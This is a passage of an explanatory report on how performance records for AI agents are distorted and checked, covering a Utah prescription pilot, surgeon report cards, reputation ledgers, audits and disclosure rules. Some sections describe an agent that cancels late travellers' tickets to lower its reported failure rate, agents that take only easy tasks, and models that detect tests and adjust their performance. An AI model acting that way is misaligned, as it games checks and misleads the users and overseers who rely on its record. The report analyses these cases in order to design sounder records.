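The rate is about 0.1% if none of the blocked renewals would have caused harm, and 9.1% if all of them would have. More approved renewals will not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes entirely from the blocked ones.

Reviewers can narrow the estimate of the overall harm rate by estimating how many of the blocked renewals would have caused harm. If one in ten would have, the overall rate would be about 1%. Doctronic rated its disagreements with a published scale of medical risk and placed them all between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings are reassuring only if they are accurate, and Doctronic made them itself.

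Supervision can also change how patients answer the agent's questions before the review. A patient who believes that a doctor will check her answers may take less care over them, or may be more honest about her drinking. The record also does not show what the agent would have done with the 28% of cases it referred if no physician had been available. Doctronic's phase-one results will therefore apply to later phases only if physicians remain available to take referrals.

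When the stakes are low, a developer can measure more directly how often trial users' objections are justified. A travel company could ask its advisers to record their objections to bookings but let a randomly chosen half of those bookings stand, provided that the traveller has agreed and the company refunds any loss. Physicians could hardly do the same with a prescription renewal they considered dangerous.

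### Blinded review and random assignment

Blinded review makes agreement a better measure. One physician records a decision without seeing the agent's recommendation, a second does so without seeing the recommendation or the first physician's decision, and a third settles any disagreement. Ideally, all of them see the patient's full health record, which would expose problems the agent failed to ask about. The sample should include renewals by ordinary physicians, presented in the same format, so that reviewers apply the same standard to the physicians and the agent.

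Two full reviews per case would also avoid the lopsided rule behind the 97% figure. Utah may get closer to this in a newer pilot, in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne creams. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* reports that two physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, which covers at least 100 patients. The second opinion will be most useful if the physicians answer separately.

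To measure outcomes, the developer needs to randomly assign eligible patients to the agent or to ordinary renewal by a physician. Researchers then follow both groups for several months. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average in age, illness and carefulness, even if nobody has measured these traits. If hospital visits then differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the method of renewal.

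The researchers must count patients in the group to which they were randomly assigned. If they moved the 28% of patients whom the agent refers into the physicians' group, the agent would keep the easy cases and leave the hard ones to the physicians. Researchers who assess the results should not know which group each patient was in, especially when they judge whether a medicine caused a fall or a faint.

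Random assignment fits best after advance reviews have shown that disagreements are rare and mild, because the agent has to make decisions for the patients assigned to it. Even then, rare outcomes require much larger trials than common ones. Suppose that 20% of patients normally run out of medicine for more than a week and that the agent reduces this to 15%. A trial would need about 900 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling of serious harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would need about 23,500 per group. The first two phases of the Utah pilot cover 1,250 patients in total, so a trial of that size could give early information about missed medicines but very little about rare serious harm.

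Utah's slides list evidence from "structured, monitored trials" as one of several possible models for long-term regulation. The state's three newer pilots keep to staged review for now, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One of them, August AI, also renews prescriptions. Licensed prescribers review each renewal beforehand at first, and afterwards in later phases.

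### Who volunteers

Trial users choose to take part, so they may differ from later customers. The office acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" among Doctronic's users. The direction of the bias is unclear. People who are comfortable with a website and can describe their medicines accurately may be easier to serve than the average patient. But a patient may have turned to the agent because she has no regular doctor, in which case nobody may have tested her kidneys for years.

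If the developer records how many medicines each patient takes, it can weight the trial results to match the mix of later users. It can't do this for traits it hasn't recorded, such as how carefully people read questions.

Random assignment doesn't remove this problem. It makes the two groups of volunteers comparable with each other, but both still consist of volunteers.

Repeat users distort a record further. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. Patients whom the agent refused or annoyed are less likely to come back, so a count of renewals gives extra weight to those it served well. Several renewals for one patient are also not independent tests. The agreement avoids part of this problem by counting patients rather than renewals in its thresholds.

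A travel company would face the same difficulties if it recruited its trial users from frequent flyers. These customers know which airports have long queues, notice impossible connections and correct the agent before it buys the ticket. The risk-neutral agent would look safer with them than with a family on its first long trip. The company could instead invite a random sample of all its customers, record how those who decline differ from those who accept, and try especially hard to include inexperienced travellers.

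Utah could now do something similar for prescriptions. In October 2026 it signed agreements with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test AI tools and report the findings, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). A health system could invite patients from its whole list of renewal requests instead of waiting for them to find a website. It could also follow the laboratory results and hospital visits of those who accept, with their consent.

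## How records are distorted and who can check them

A developer can mislead customers with a record in which every figure is correct, because it chooses which trips to count. Suppose the moderate travel agent handles 300 trips a month and its travellers miss 2% of their flights, or about six a month. The number varies by chance, and the best month of the year will have about 2.4 missed flights on average, or 0.8% of trips. If the developer advertises only that month's results, the apparent rate is less than half the true one. The best of ten honest records also looks too good by chance, but here the developer has hidden the other eleven months.

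Withdrawing a product can also make a developer's record look better. Suppose a developer releases four agents that each handle 1,000 trips, and their travellers miss 1%, 2%, 3% and 6% of flights. The developer withdraws the worst agent and publishes the combined rate for the other three, which is 2%. That figure is accurate for those three, but the average across all four is 3%, which is a better guide to how the developer's next agent will perform. Statisticians call this distortion survivorship bias.

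A company can also distort its record by leaving out customers. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, charged an automated adviser called Hedgeable with publishing misleading comparisons between its clients' returns and those of two competitors. According to the SEC, Hedgeable had included fewer than 4% of its client accounts, and those accounts had done better than average. Hedgeable paid an $80,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

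### Distortions in the agent's own work

An agent can also distort its own record before anyone decides what to publish. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another, warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Handing difficult tasks to people has much the same effect. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, books 800 of them and passes the other 200 to support staff. Eight of the agent's travellers miss their flights, as do 12 of the staff's. The agent's own rate of missed flights is 1%, while the rate for the whole service is 2%. The developer shouldn't count a handover as a failure, since each one may well have been the right decision. But a customer needs to see how often the agent hands over requests and what happens to everyone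 who asks for a trip.

The agent may also improve the reported figure without improving the service. Suppose the record counts a missed flight only if the traveller still holds a ticket when the gate closes. A developer who trains the risk-neutral agent to lower the missed-flight rate may end up with one that cancels the ticket of any traveller who is running late. If 40 of every 1,000 travellers would have missed their flights and the agent cancelled 30 of their tickets, the reported rate would fall from 4% to 1%, but all 40 would still be stranded. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

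An agent that behaves well when little is at stake can earn permission to make riskier decisions. Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", in which agents with little reputation face spending caps and compulsory oversight, while those with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. This is sensible if an agent behaves the same way at both levels, but it gives a dishonest operator a reason to act honestly until there is enough to steal. Suppose the operator earns €2 from each honest booking and expects to make 1,000 more. Its reputation is then worth €2,000, so once customers let its agent spend €5,000 unsupervised, the operator gains more by stealing that money than by staying honest. The merchant Trifonov did the same when the officer's posting ended.

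Tomašev and colleagues expect the fear of losing future earnings to keep agents honest, but this works only while those earnings exceed the gain from a single betrayal. A deposit that the operator forfeits after a betrayal can make up the difference. A deposit may not help if the problem lies in the model rather than its operator. Their paper cites experiments in which advanced models detected that researchers were testing them, and others in which models adjusted their performance on tests.

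### Report cards for heart surgeons

The best-studied example of people avoiding hard cases to protect a public record comes from heart surgery. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass operations, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so in principle taking difficult cases should not have hurt a surgeon's record.

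Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why surgeons might avoid the sickest patients anyway:

- A surgeon who examines a patient knows things that the state's database does not contain, so she can pick patients who are healthier than they look on paper.
- If good and bad surgeons differ mainly in how well they treat very sick patients, a bad surgeon can hide among the good ones by operating on healthy people.
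- Even a fair adjustment leaves more luck in the results of risky operations, and a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation.

To find out whether this happened, the study used insurance claims from 1987 to 1994 for nearly all elderly Americans on Medicare who entered hospital with a new heart attack or for a bypass. Surgeons can decline to operate on frail patients, but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. If report cards made surgeons more selective, bypass patients in the two states should have become healthier compared with bypass patients elsewhere, while heart attack patients should not have changed. The study measured illness by the cost of each patient's hospital care in the year before admission.

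| Change in previous year's hospital costs, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |

In the full analysis, which controls for differences between hospitals, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients showed no such decline in illness.

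With report cards, healthier heart attack patients, those who had not been in hospital the year before, received more bypasses and gained slightly from them. Sicker patients, who had been in hospital, received no more bypasses and fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way of opening blocked arteries. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by roughly two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks by just under half a point. Hospital costs rose by about 4% for the average patient. Report cards seemed to direct more of the severely ill patients to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

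Among people who had a bypass, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, so the researchers would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had looked only at that group. Earlier researchers had found similar improvements and concluded that the report cards had made surgery better. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to the healthier mix of patients.

Some evidence supports New York's report cards on bypass surgery. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found no sign that elderly New Yorkers had lost access to surgery. The share who went to another state for a bypass fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992, and heart attack patients became more likely to have the operation. Deaths within 30 days fell by 33%, compared with 19% nationwide, even though New York's patients went into surgery with a higher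 measured risk. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, cites a study by Hannan and colleagues in which New York's risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45% between 1989 and 1992. Surgeons with good, middling and poor records all improved.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Dranove and colleagues also found that more heart attack patients had bypasses, so a rise in the total number of operations can't show whether surgeons were avoiding the sickest people. The studies do disagree about whether New York's bypass patients were becoming sicker or healthier. Some of that disagreement may be because they covered different years and Peterson and colleagues looked only at New York.

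Surgeons' survey answers support the idea that they avoided risky cases. In a survey that Leivaditis and colleagues describe, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state did not publish results for torn aorta operations.

The evidence that report cards did harm overall is less secure. The increase in deaths among sicker patients was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and the increase in costs was no longer significant when the researchers compared the two states only with three neighbours. The data also cover at most the first four years, and report cards may have driven out weaker surgeons over a longer period. A 2006 study by Jha and Epstein, summarised by MDedge, found that New York surgeons with poor grades were more likely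 to retire or stop practising, although the reports did not change hospitals' market shares. If the worst surgeons leave, average performance improves and patients benefit, even if no individual surgeon gets better.

The study also suggests a better way to design records. California and Wisconsin published death rates for everyone with a given illness, rather than only for those who had a given operation, so a hospital couldn't improve its figures by refusing to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that these reports changed which patients received treatment, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points. They had not expected much effect, because the federal government was already publishing similar figures. The developer of an AI travel agent could likewise follow up everyone who asks for a trip, including those the agent turns away, to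 see whether refused travellers book for themselves and miss more flights.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Risk adjustment means comparing agents as if they had handled equally difficult tasks. Suppose the moderate agent competes with a rival company's agent that mostly handles easy trips:

| Trips | Moderate agent: missed flights | Rival agent: missed flights |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 of 4,000 (0.5%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |
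| Hard | 180 of 6,000 (3%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| All | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 150 of 10,000 (1.5%) |

The rival has the better overall rate only because 90% of its trips are easy. Its travellers miss flights twice as often on both easy and hard trips.

Evaluations of surgery often correct for this by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected for those patients. For the travel agents, the expected number comes from the combined results of both. Together they missed 110 flights in 13,000 easy trips (0.85%) and 240 in 7,000 hard ones (3.43%). At those rates, the moderate agent's mix of trips would produce about 240 missed flights and the rival's about 110. The developer then calculates

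adjusted rate = (actual failures / expected failures) × overall rate.

The overall rate is 350 missed flights in 20,000 trips, or 1.75%. That gives adjusted rates of 1.46% for the moderate agent and 2.38% for the rival, which reverses their ranking.

The correction works only for differences that somebody has recorded. Suppose half of all hard trips involve small children, and travellers miss 5% of flights on those trips and 1% on the other hard ones. An agent that accepts everybody has a missed-flight rate of 3% on hard trips. An equally good agent that turns families away has a rate of 1%, and if the database has no field for children, this agent will look three times as reliable even after the adjustment. Adding the field would fix this. But the agent reads the whole conversation and may pick up other signs of a difficult trip that the database lacks, just as a surgeon may notice risks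 in a patient that the state's analysts have no record of.

If the agent decides which trips count as hard, it can lower its adjusted failure rate by labelling ordinary trips as hard, because that raises the number of failures expected. The developer should base the label on facts that come from a source other than the agent, such as the airport's size and its record of delays.

A risk adjustment that is roughly right on average can still be wrong for the most dangerous cases. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention*, a study of angioplasty in England and Wales, explains that if a model underestimates the danger in the riskiest cases, the doctors who accept them will look worse than they are. It cites evidence that EuroSCORE II, a widely used model, was poorly calibrated for emergency heart surgery. The riskiest cases are also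 the rarest, so there are few results to use in correcting the model.

Some states have left extreme cases out of the published figures so that doctors are less reluctant to take them. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors became less reluctant to treat patients whose hearts were failing after a heart attack once those patients no longer counted in the figures. A travel developer could similarly exclude trips during airport strikes, so that its agent has no reason to refuse stranded passengers. The main figures would then contain no information about strikes, so the developer should publish the results of those trips separately.

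Even a perfect adjustment for difficulty would not remove luck. The number of missed flights typically varies by about one among 100 easy trips with a 1% risk, and by about 2.4 among 100 hard trips with a 6% risk. A company that fears a bad headline more than it values a good one will therefore still prefer the easy trips.

### Reputation systems for agents

Several researchers want to build records into the markets where AI agents hire one another. The travel agent could then look up translation agents' past results and automatically choose one to translate a visa form. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an agent's reputation, which is its public, verifiable history, from trust, which is the threshold a customer sets for a particular task. An agent might have an excellent reputation and still fall below a customer's threshold for a medical translation.

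In the simplest proposed design, each completed task becomes an entry in a ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. The entry records whether the agent succeeded, met the deadline and stayed within its limits, what resources it used, and how the customer judged the quality of the work.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adds information about how each result was checked. Each entry lists the agent, the task, the outcome, the time, and the method and strength of the check, with a field for later disputes or penalties. The system keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work and gives more weight to recent results and stronger checks.

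Chishti and colleagues give the example of a company that needs an expert to examine the code that controls $10 million of assets. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate according to automated tests, but only ten security audits, which automated scanners checked. A second agent has completed only 50 debugging tasks, but 30 security audits with an 85% success rate according to human experts. A single score would probably favour the first agent. The card for security audits favours the second, although with only 30 audits its true success rate could be as low as about 70%. The system is still a proposal, and Chishti and colleagues leave open how to turn the strength of a check into a number.

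**How scores change.** Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, give an explicit formula. After each task,

new score = η · old score + (1 − η) · (P − κΩ − μΨ),

where P measures performance on the latest task, Ω is the share of all past tasks the agent has failed, and Ψ is the average level of suspicious or poor behaviour in its recent tasks. The designer chooses the weights η, κ and μ, and the system keeps the score between 0 and 1. A high η gives the system a long memory, while κ and μ set the penalties for old failures and recent trouble.

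The formula doesn't account for how much was at stake in each task. Suppose η is 0.95, the penalties are zero, and an agent with a score of 0.90 fails completely at a task. Its score falls to 0.855, then rises back above 0.90 after eight perfect tasks. Penalties would slow the recovery, but the agent could still lose a customer €5,000 and restore its score by booking a few €20 bus tickets. A better formula would weight each task by the money or harm involved, and a customer about to spend €5,000 would look only at results for large purchases.

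Kumal and colleagues tested their system on 150 tasks with 19 agents, repeating the experiment five times. The system completed 89.1% of tasks when it chose agents only by their skills, 90.4% when it also considered reputation, and 93.3% with all its features. With only five runs, the gain from adding reputation could be due to chance. In a separate test, the system contained 99.3% of the output from malicious agents. These results are promising, but the agents in this controlled experiment could not pick their own tasks or return under a new name.

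**Why a tamper-proof ledger can hold false entries.** Both of these systems use a blockchain, a shared database designed so that no single participant can rewrite it. This prevents a developer from deleting last year's failures. Chishti and colleagues point out that digital signatures alone would not, since whoever runs an ordinary log can drop entries even if each remaining one carries a valid signature. But a blockchain preserves whatever people put into it, and a false entry can get in by several routes:

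- A customer falsely reports failures in order to ruin a competitor's agent.
- An agent and the party that checks its work agree to approve everything.
- One operator creates hundreds of fake customers, who each buy a cheap ticket and report a success.
- The judge makes an honest mistake. In DART, for example, a language model scores the quality of the work.
- Nobody records the task at all, so there is no entry to protect.

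Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning checkers at random and having a second checker review important tasks, which makes collusion harder. Tomašev and colleagues propose a system for disputes. The agent pays a deposit before it starts, and the task counts as a success unless the customer objects within a fixed period and pays a matching deposit. A panel of people or AI agents then decides who is right. If an error is discovered after that period, the agent keeps its money but its score still falls.

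This would work for a business that checks every delivery. It would work less well for travellers, because some never learn that they overpaid, and those who do may not want to risk a deposit for the sake of €80. The ledger would permanently record such trips as successes.

### Declaring metrics in advance

The easiest protection against selective reporting is for the developer to publish its plan before it sees any results. The plan should state which trips it will include, what counts as a missed flight, which metrics the developer will report, how it will adjust for difficulty, and when the reporting period ends. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason.

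A developer who chooses which measure to report after seeing the results can find a difference between agents where none exists. Suppose two agents are equally good and a developer compares them on 20 independent measures, using the usual 5% significance level. The chance that at least one measure shows a "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developer had named one measure in advance, the chance would have been 5%.

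Nobody can foresee every way an agent might fail, so a plan must allow new measures to be added. If travellers start arriving at the wrong airport, the developer should report how many did and mark that figure as a later addition. The plan also can't prevent the agent from gaming the metrics listed in it. In the case of the cancelled tickets, a fixed definition of a missed flight would preserve the loophole. The developer could close it by also reporting how many travellers reached their destination on the planned day.

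### Audits and access to logs

Someone outside the company still has to check that the developer followed its plan. Developers have reasons to overstate how good their products are, and many also lack the means to judge them. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents. The developers ranked risks largely by what would harm the business, such as poor performance or lost customers, and had no reliable way to tell whether their safeguards worked. The study covered only one company, but IBM had an ethics board and tools for overseeing AI, so conditions may be no better at smaller firms.

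An auditor has to check a record for both false entries and omissions. If the record is a log of trips, she can find false entries by comparing logged trips with outside evidence, such as airline records of who boarded. This won't reveal missing trips, because she is only checking trips that are in the log. To find those, she has to start from an outside source, such as card payments, and look for each purchase in the log.

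This second check can work with a few hundred cases. Suppose an agent made 10,000 bookings, 200 travellers missed their flights, and the developer deleted half of those failures. The published rate falls from 2% to about 1%, and 1% of all bookings are missing from the log. An auditor who picks 300 bookings at random from the payment records has a 95% chance of finding at least one that is missing from the log. She could also ask the developer to number every request as it arrives, so that a deletion leaves a gap. She needs this numbering to check requests the agent refused, because payment records do not include them.

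With the raw logs, outsiders can confirm the totals, apply a different definition of success, look for signs that the agent turned away families, and compare the agent's stated probabilities with what happened. But the logs contain passport numbers, home addresses and the dates when people's houses are empty. A reasonable compromise is to publish the totals, give approved researchers a version without names, and let only the auditor see everything.

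Tomašev and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs for sensitive data. With these cryptographic methods, a developer can prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. For example, it could prove that its log contains 100 missed flights in 9,900 trips. The proof would be valid even if the developer had deleted another 100 failures beforehand, so the auditor would still need to check the payment records, though she wouldn't need to redo the arithmetic.

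If the developer chooses the auditor, pays her and can veto her report, customers will see only favourable audits. The developer can reduce this problem by committing before the audit begins to publish the report, favourable or not. A regulator or trade body could go further and assign auditors at random. But an audit confined to the developer's figures still depends on the judgment of whoever produced them. In Utah, the doctors who judged the prescription agent worked for the company that made it.

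### Rules on advertised performance

Financial regulators have dealt with flattering records for decades. The SEC's Marketing Rule, which American investment advisers have had to follow since November 2022, requires advertisements to be fair and balanced in which results and periods they include or leave out. Advisers who publish returns must show them for the past one, five and ten years, or for the life of the portfolio if it is shorter, unless they are advertising a private fund. This makes it much harder to advertise a single good month. A similar rule for AI agents might require results for the last 1,000 and 10,000 trips.

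The rule is stricter about hypothetical performance, meaning results that no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved. This includes projections and tests of a strategy on old prices. An adviser may advertise such results only if it

- has policies to ensure that they are relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals;
- explains the criteria and assumptions behind the calculation;
- gives enough information for the audience to understand the risks and limits of relying on them.

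The SEC has said that advisers generally won't be able to meet the first condition in advertisements to the general public.

The SEC's first case under the new rule, in August 2023, concerned Titan, an app-based adviser. Titan had advertised "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. According to the SEC, it had not told readers that this figure assumed the results of the first three weeks would continue for a year. A gain of about 21% every three weeks compounds to roughly that return over a year. Titan agreed to pay more than $1 million, again without admitting or denying the findings.

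A simulated travel record is hypothetical performance in much the same sense, since no traveller took the trips. Its results depend on assumptions about delays and customers that buyers can't see, so the SEC's conditions would suit it well. But the Marketing Rule covers only investment advisers, so a developer advertising an AI agent that books travel would mainly have to comply with general laws against deceptive advertising.

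### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates performance claims, but its main duties apply only to systems it classes as "high-risk", such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used to measure this, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy. The Act does not prescribe a metric, so developers still have considerable freedom to choose a flattering one.

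High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, and developers must store any logs under their control for at least six months. The logs give an auditor something to examine, although six months may be too short to capture enough rare failures.

Article 73 requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers must report an incident as soon as they establish that their system caused it or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. As with the American crash reports, developers do not have to report how much people used the system.

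The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

An AI agent that books holidays would not normally count as high-risk, so even after those dates its developer would not have to declare how often travellers miss their flights. The company that made the underlying language model may have a separate duty. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, but a missed connection would not count as a serious incident.

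## Presenting a record so that users can rely on it

No law requires the developer of an AI travel agent to publish how often travellers miss their flights, so users see only what developers volunteer, which so far is very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet browser, as they stood at the end of 2025. It looked for 45 pieces of public information about each agent, eight of them on safety, evaluation and social impact. Of the 240 entries in that category, 135 were empty. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four products (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it.

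The index listed public information under all eight safety headings for Claude Code, but under only one for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. The researchers found no published safety evaluation, outside test or benchmark score for Comet, which makes purchases and bookings with little chance for the user to intervene. An empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing, because the index uses only public information and only four companies sent substantive corrections.

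An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found internal safety results for five of 67 systems and external ones for six. It used different criteria for inclusion, so comparing the two editions doesn't show whether disclosure has improved. Even a full set of safety entries would be of limited use to a traveller, because a safety evaluation describes how an agent behaved in tests, and she wants to know how other people's trips turned out.

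### The pension-plan model

Clatterbuck and colleagues take their model of a good record from the 401(k), the usual American workplace pension. A saver picks from a menu of funds, and managers she never meets make the individual investments. Under a 1974 law and later regulations, the plan has to show her each fund's returns over the past one, five and ten years, with the returns of a broad market index for the same periods beside them. It must also set the funds out in a chart or similar format that makes them easy to compare. (Options that pay a fixed rate are exempt from the rule on past returns.)

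The report reproduces a table in a similar spirit from the broker Charles Schwab. It shows how three model portfolios would have performed between 1970 and 2014:

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Annualised return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Maximum loss | −14.0% | −32.3% | −44.4% |

A saver can see from the table that moving from the moderate to the aggressive portfolio would have earned her 0.6 points more a year and exposed her to a worst loss 12 points larger. Without the last row, the aggressive portfolio would look like the obvious choice. She doesn't need to understand how anyone picks shares to make this comparison. Experts have also limited her options by leaving out any portfolio made up entirely of stocks.

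Some of this also applies to travel agents. In both cases, a company offers a few preset attitudes to risk, and customers can't judge individual decisions and need to see the benefits and bad outcomes side by side.

The index is harder to copy for agents because nobody publishes a market rate of missed flights, as they do for stock returns, so the developer has to build its own comparison group. The time periods used for funds don't suit agents well either, because a fund may follow the same strategy for ten years, while few agents keep the same configuration for one. And everybody who holds a fund for the same period gets the same return before fees and taxes, whereas an agent's 2% rate of missed flights may combine 1% for travellers from large airports with 6% for those from small ones.

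As long as a travel agent and the kinds of trip it books stay the same, its rate of missed flights should predict its future performance better than a fund's past returns predict the fund's. High past returns are a poor guide to future returns, partly because other investors compete for the same opportunities. Travellers compete less, since one who makes her connection usually doesn't reduce anyone else's chance of making theirs.

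### How people use performance figures

Most experiments on reliance predate AI agents. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), one of the few on everyday agents, had 248 people use a language-model agent for six simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, while the researchers varied how much people took part in planning and in execution. The agent worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But participants easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely looked plausible.

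When an agent shows its plan and asks for approval, users may not be able to judge the risk from the plan alone. An itinerary with a 50-minute connection looks equally sensible whether travellers miss that connection 1% of the time or 20%. More explanation may not help. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system's advice, including its wrong advice, without making their joint decisions more accurate. Designs that forced people to think before accepting advice reduced this overreliance, but people found them less convenient.

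People's stated trust is also an uncertain guide to what they do. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), participants decided how much money to give a human adviser or one of three automated ones, which had passed different levels of quality checks. They rated the three automated advisers as equally trustworthy, but the amounts they invested seemed to depend on whether the adviser had passed formal verification, a mathematical check that software meets its specification. Stated trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in the money invested. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) also cites evidence that reported trust and reliance can differ. A developer who asks users whether a record is reassuring may therefore learn little about whether it helps them choose.

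**Stated and observed accuracy.** *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the experiments that come closest to testing a published track record. In them, 1,994 Americans predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each participant made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some participants knew nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in an earlier data set. Every group saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the stated accuracy.

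People followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had read 60%, 70% or no figure. After 20 predictions, everyone learned that the model had been right 80% of the time. The accuracy they had first read still affected how often they switched to the model's answer over the next 20 predictions, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation, down from about 6% before the feedback.

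In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right in either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. When it was right in all of them, people who had read that it was 90% accurate still followed it more than those who had read 60%. When it was right in 55%, there was no detectable difference between the two groups. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy again changed how much people relied on the model, whatever accuracy had been claimed. When the claims were further apart, at 50% and 90%, they still affected reliance even if observed accuracy was low.

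Participants seem to have given those 20 cases too much weight. The claims came from tests on 500 people. If the 20 new cases were of the same kind, pooling the two sets of results would lower a claim of 90% only to 89.6% and raise a claim of 60% only to 60.8%. But the participants had read only that the earlier data set was "large", and they could reasonably have suspected that it differed from the cases in front of them. Travellers will be in the same position if a developer publishes a rate without saying how many trips it covers or which ones.

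Publishing an accuracy figure doesn't always increase users' trust in a system or help them rely on it appropriately. In an experiment reported in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), people used a model's help to judge whether texts were deceptive. Neither guidelines nor a statement of the model's accuracy significantly increased their trust in it. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain what an accuracy figure meant. People understood the figure better, but they didn't necessarily rely on the system more appropriately or perform better with its help.

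**Seeing an algorithm err.** *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. Participants and a statistical model both forecast either how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and nearly twice as large for the states. Each participant then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's (their own or, in one experiment, somebody else's).

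People who had first watched the model make forecasts and seen the correct answers were less likely to choose it, because they had seen it make mistakes. The 741 participants who watched both the model and a person were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them had seen it do better overall. In the first experiment, people who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 for those who had seen no results. Seeing their own errors lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could be due to chance.

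However, in one of the four experiments that varied what participants saw, the drop was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model perform better. Participants also saw results case by case, and a table of averages might have made the model's advantage harder to overlook.

People may not lose more trust in machines than in humans after a failure, either. In the experiment with financial advisers, trust differed greatly between participants whose investment failed and those whose investment succeeded. If anything, the human adviser seemed to lose the most trust after a failure, though that effect was small and unclear. In both studies, a few visible outcomes had a large influence. This puts the risk-neutral travel agent at a disadvantage, because its errors are conspicuous and the hours it saves its other customers are easy to forget.

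One remedy is to give people some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. An AI travel agent could let customers add a margin of up to 20 minutes to any airport arrival. The developer should count adjusted trips separately, because they don't show what the agent would have done unaided.

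### Rare events, percentages and warnings

Reading how often flights are missed tends to leave a traveller with a different impression than taking trips does. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. People who read the odds of a gamble often give a rare outcome too much weight. Those who learn the odds by trying the gamble repeatedly often give it too little, partly because many of them never encounter it.

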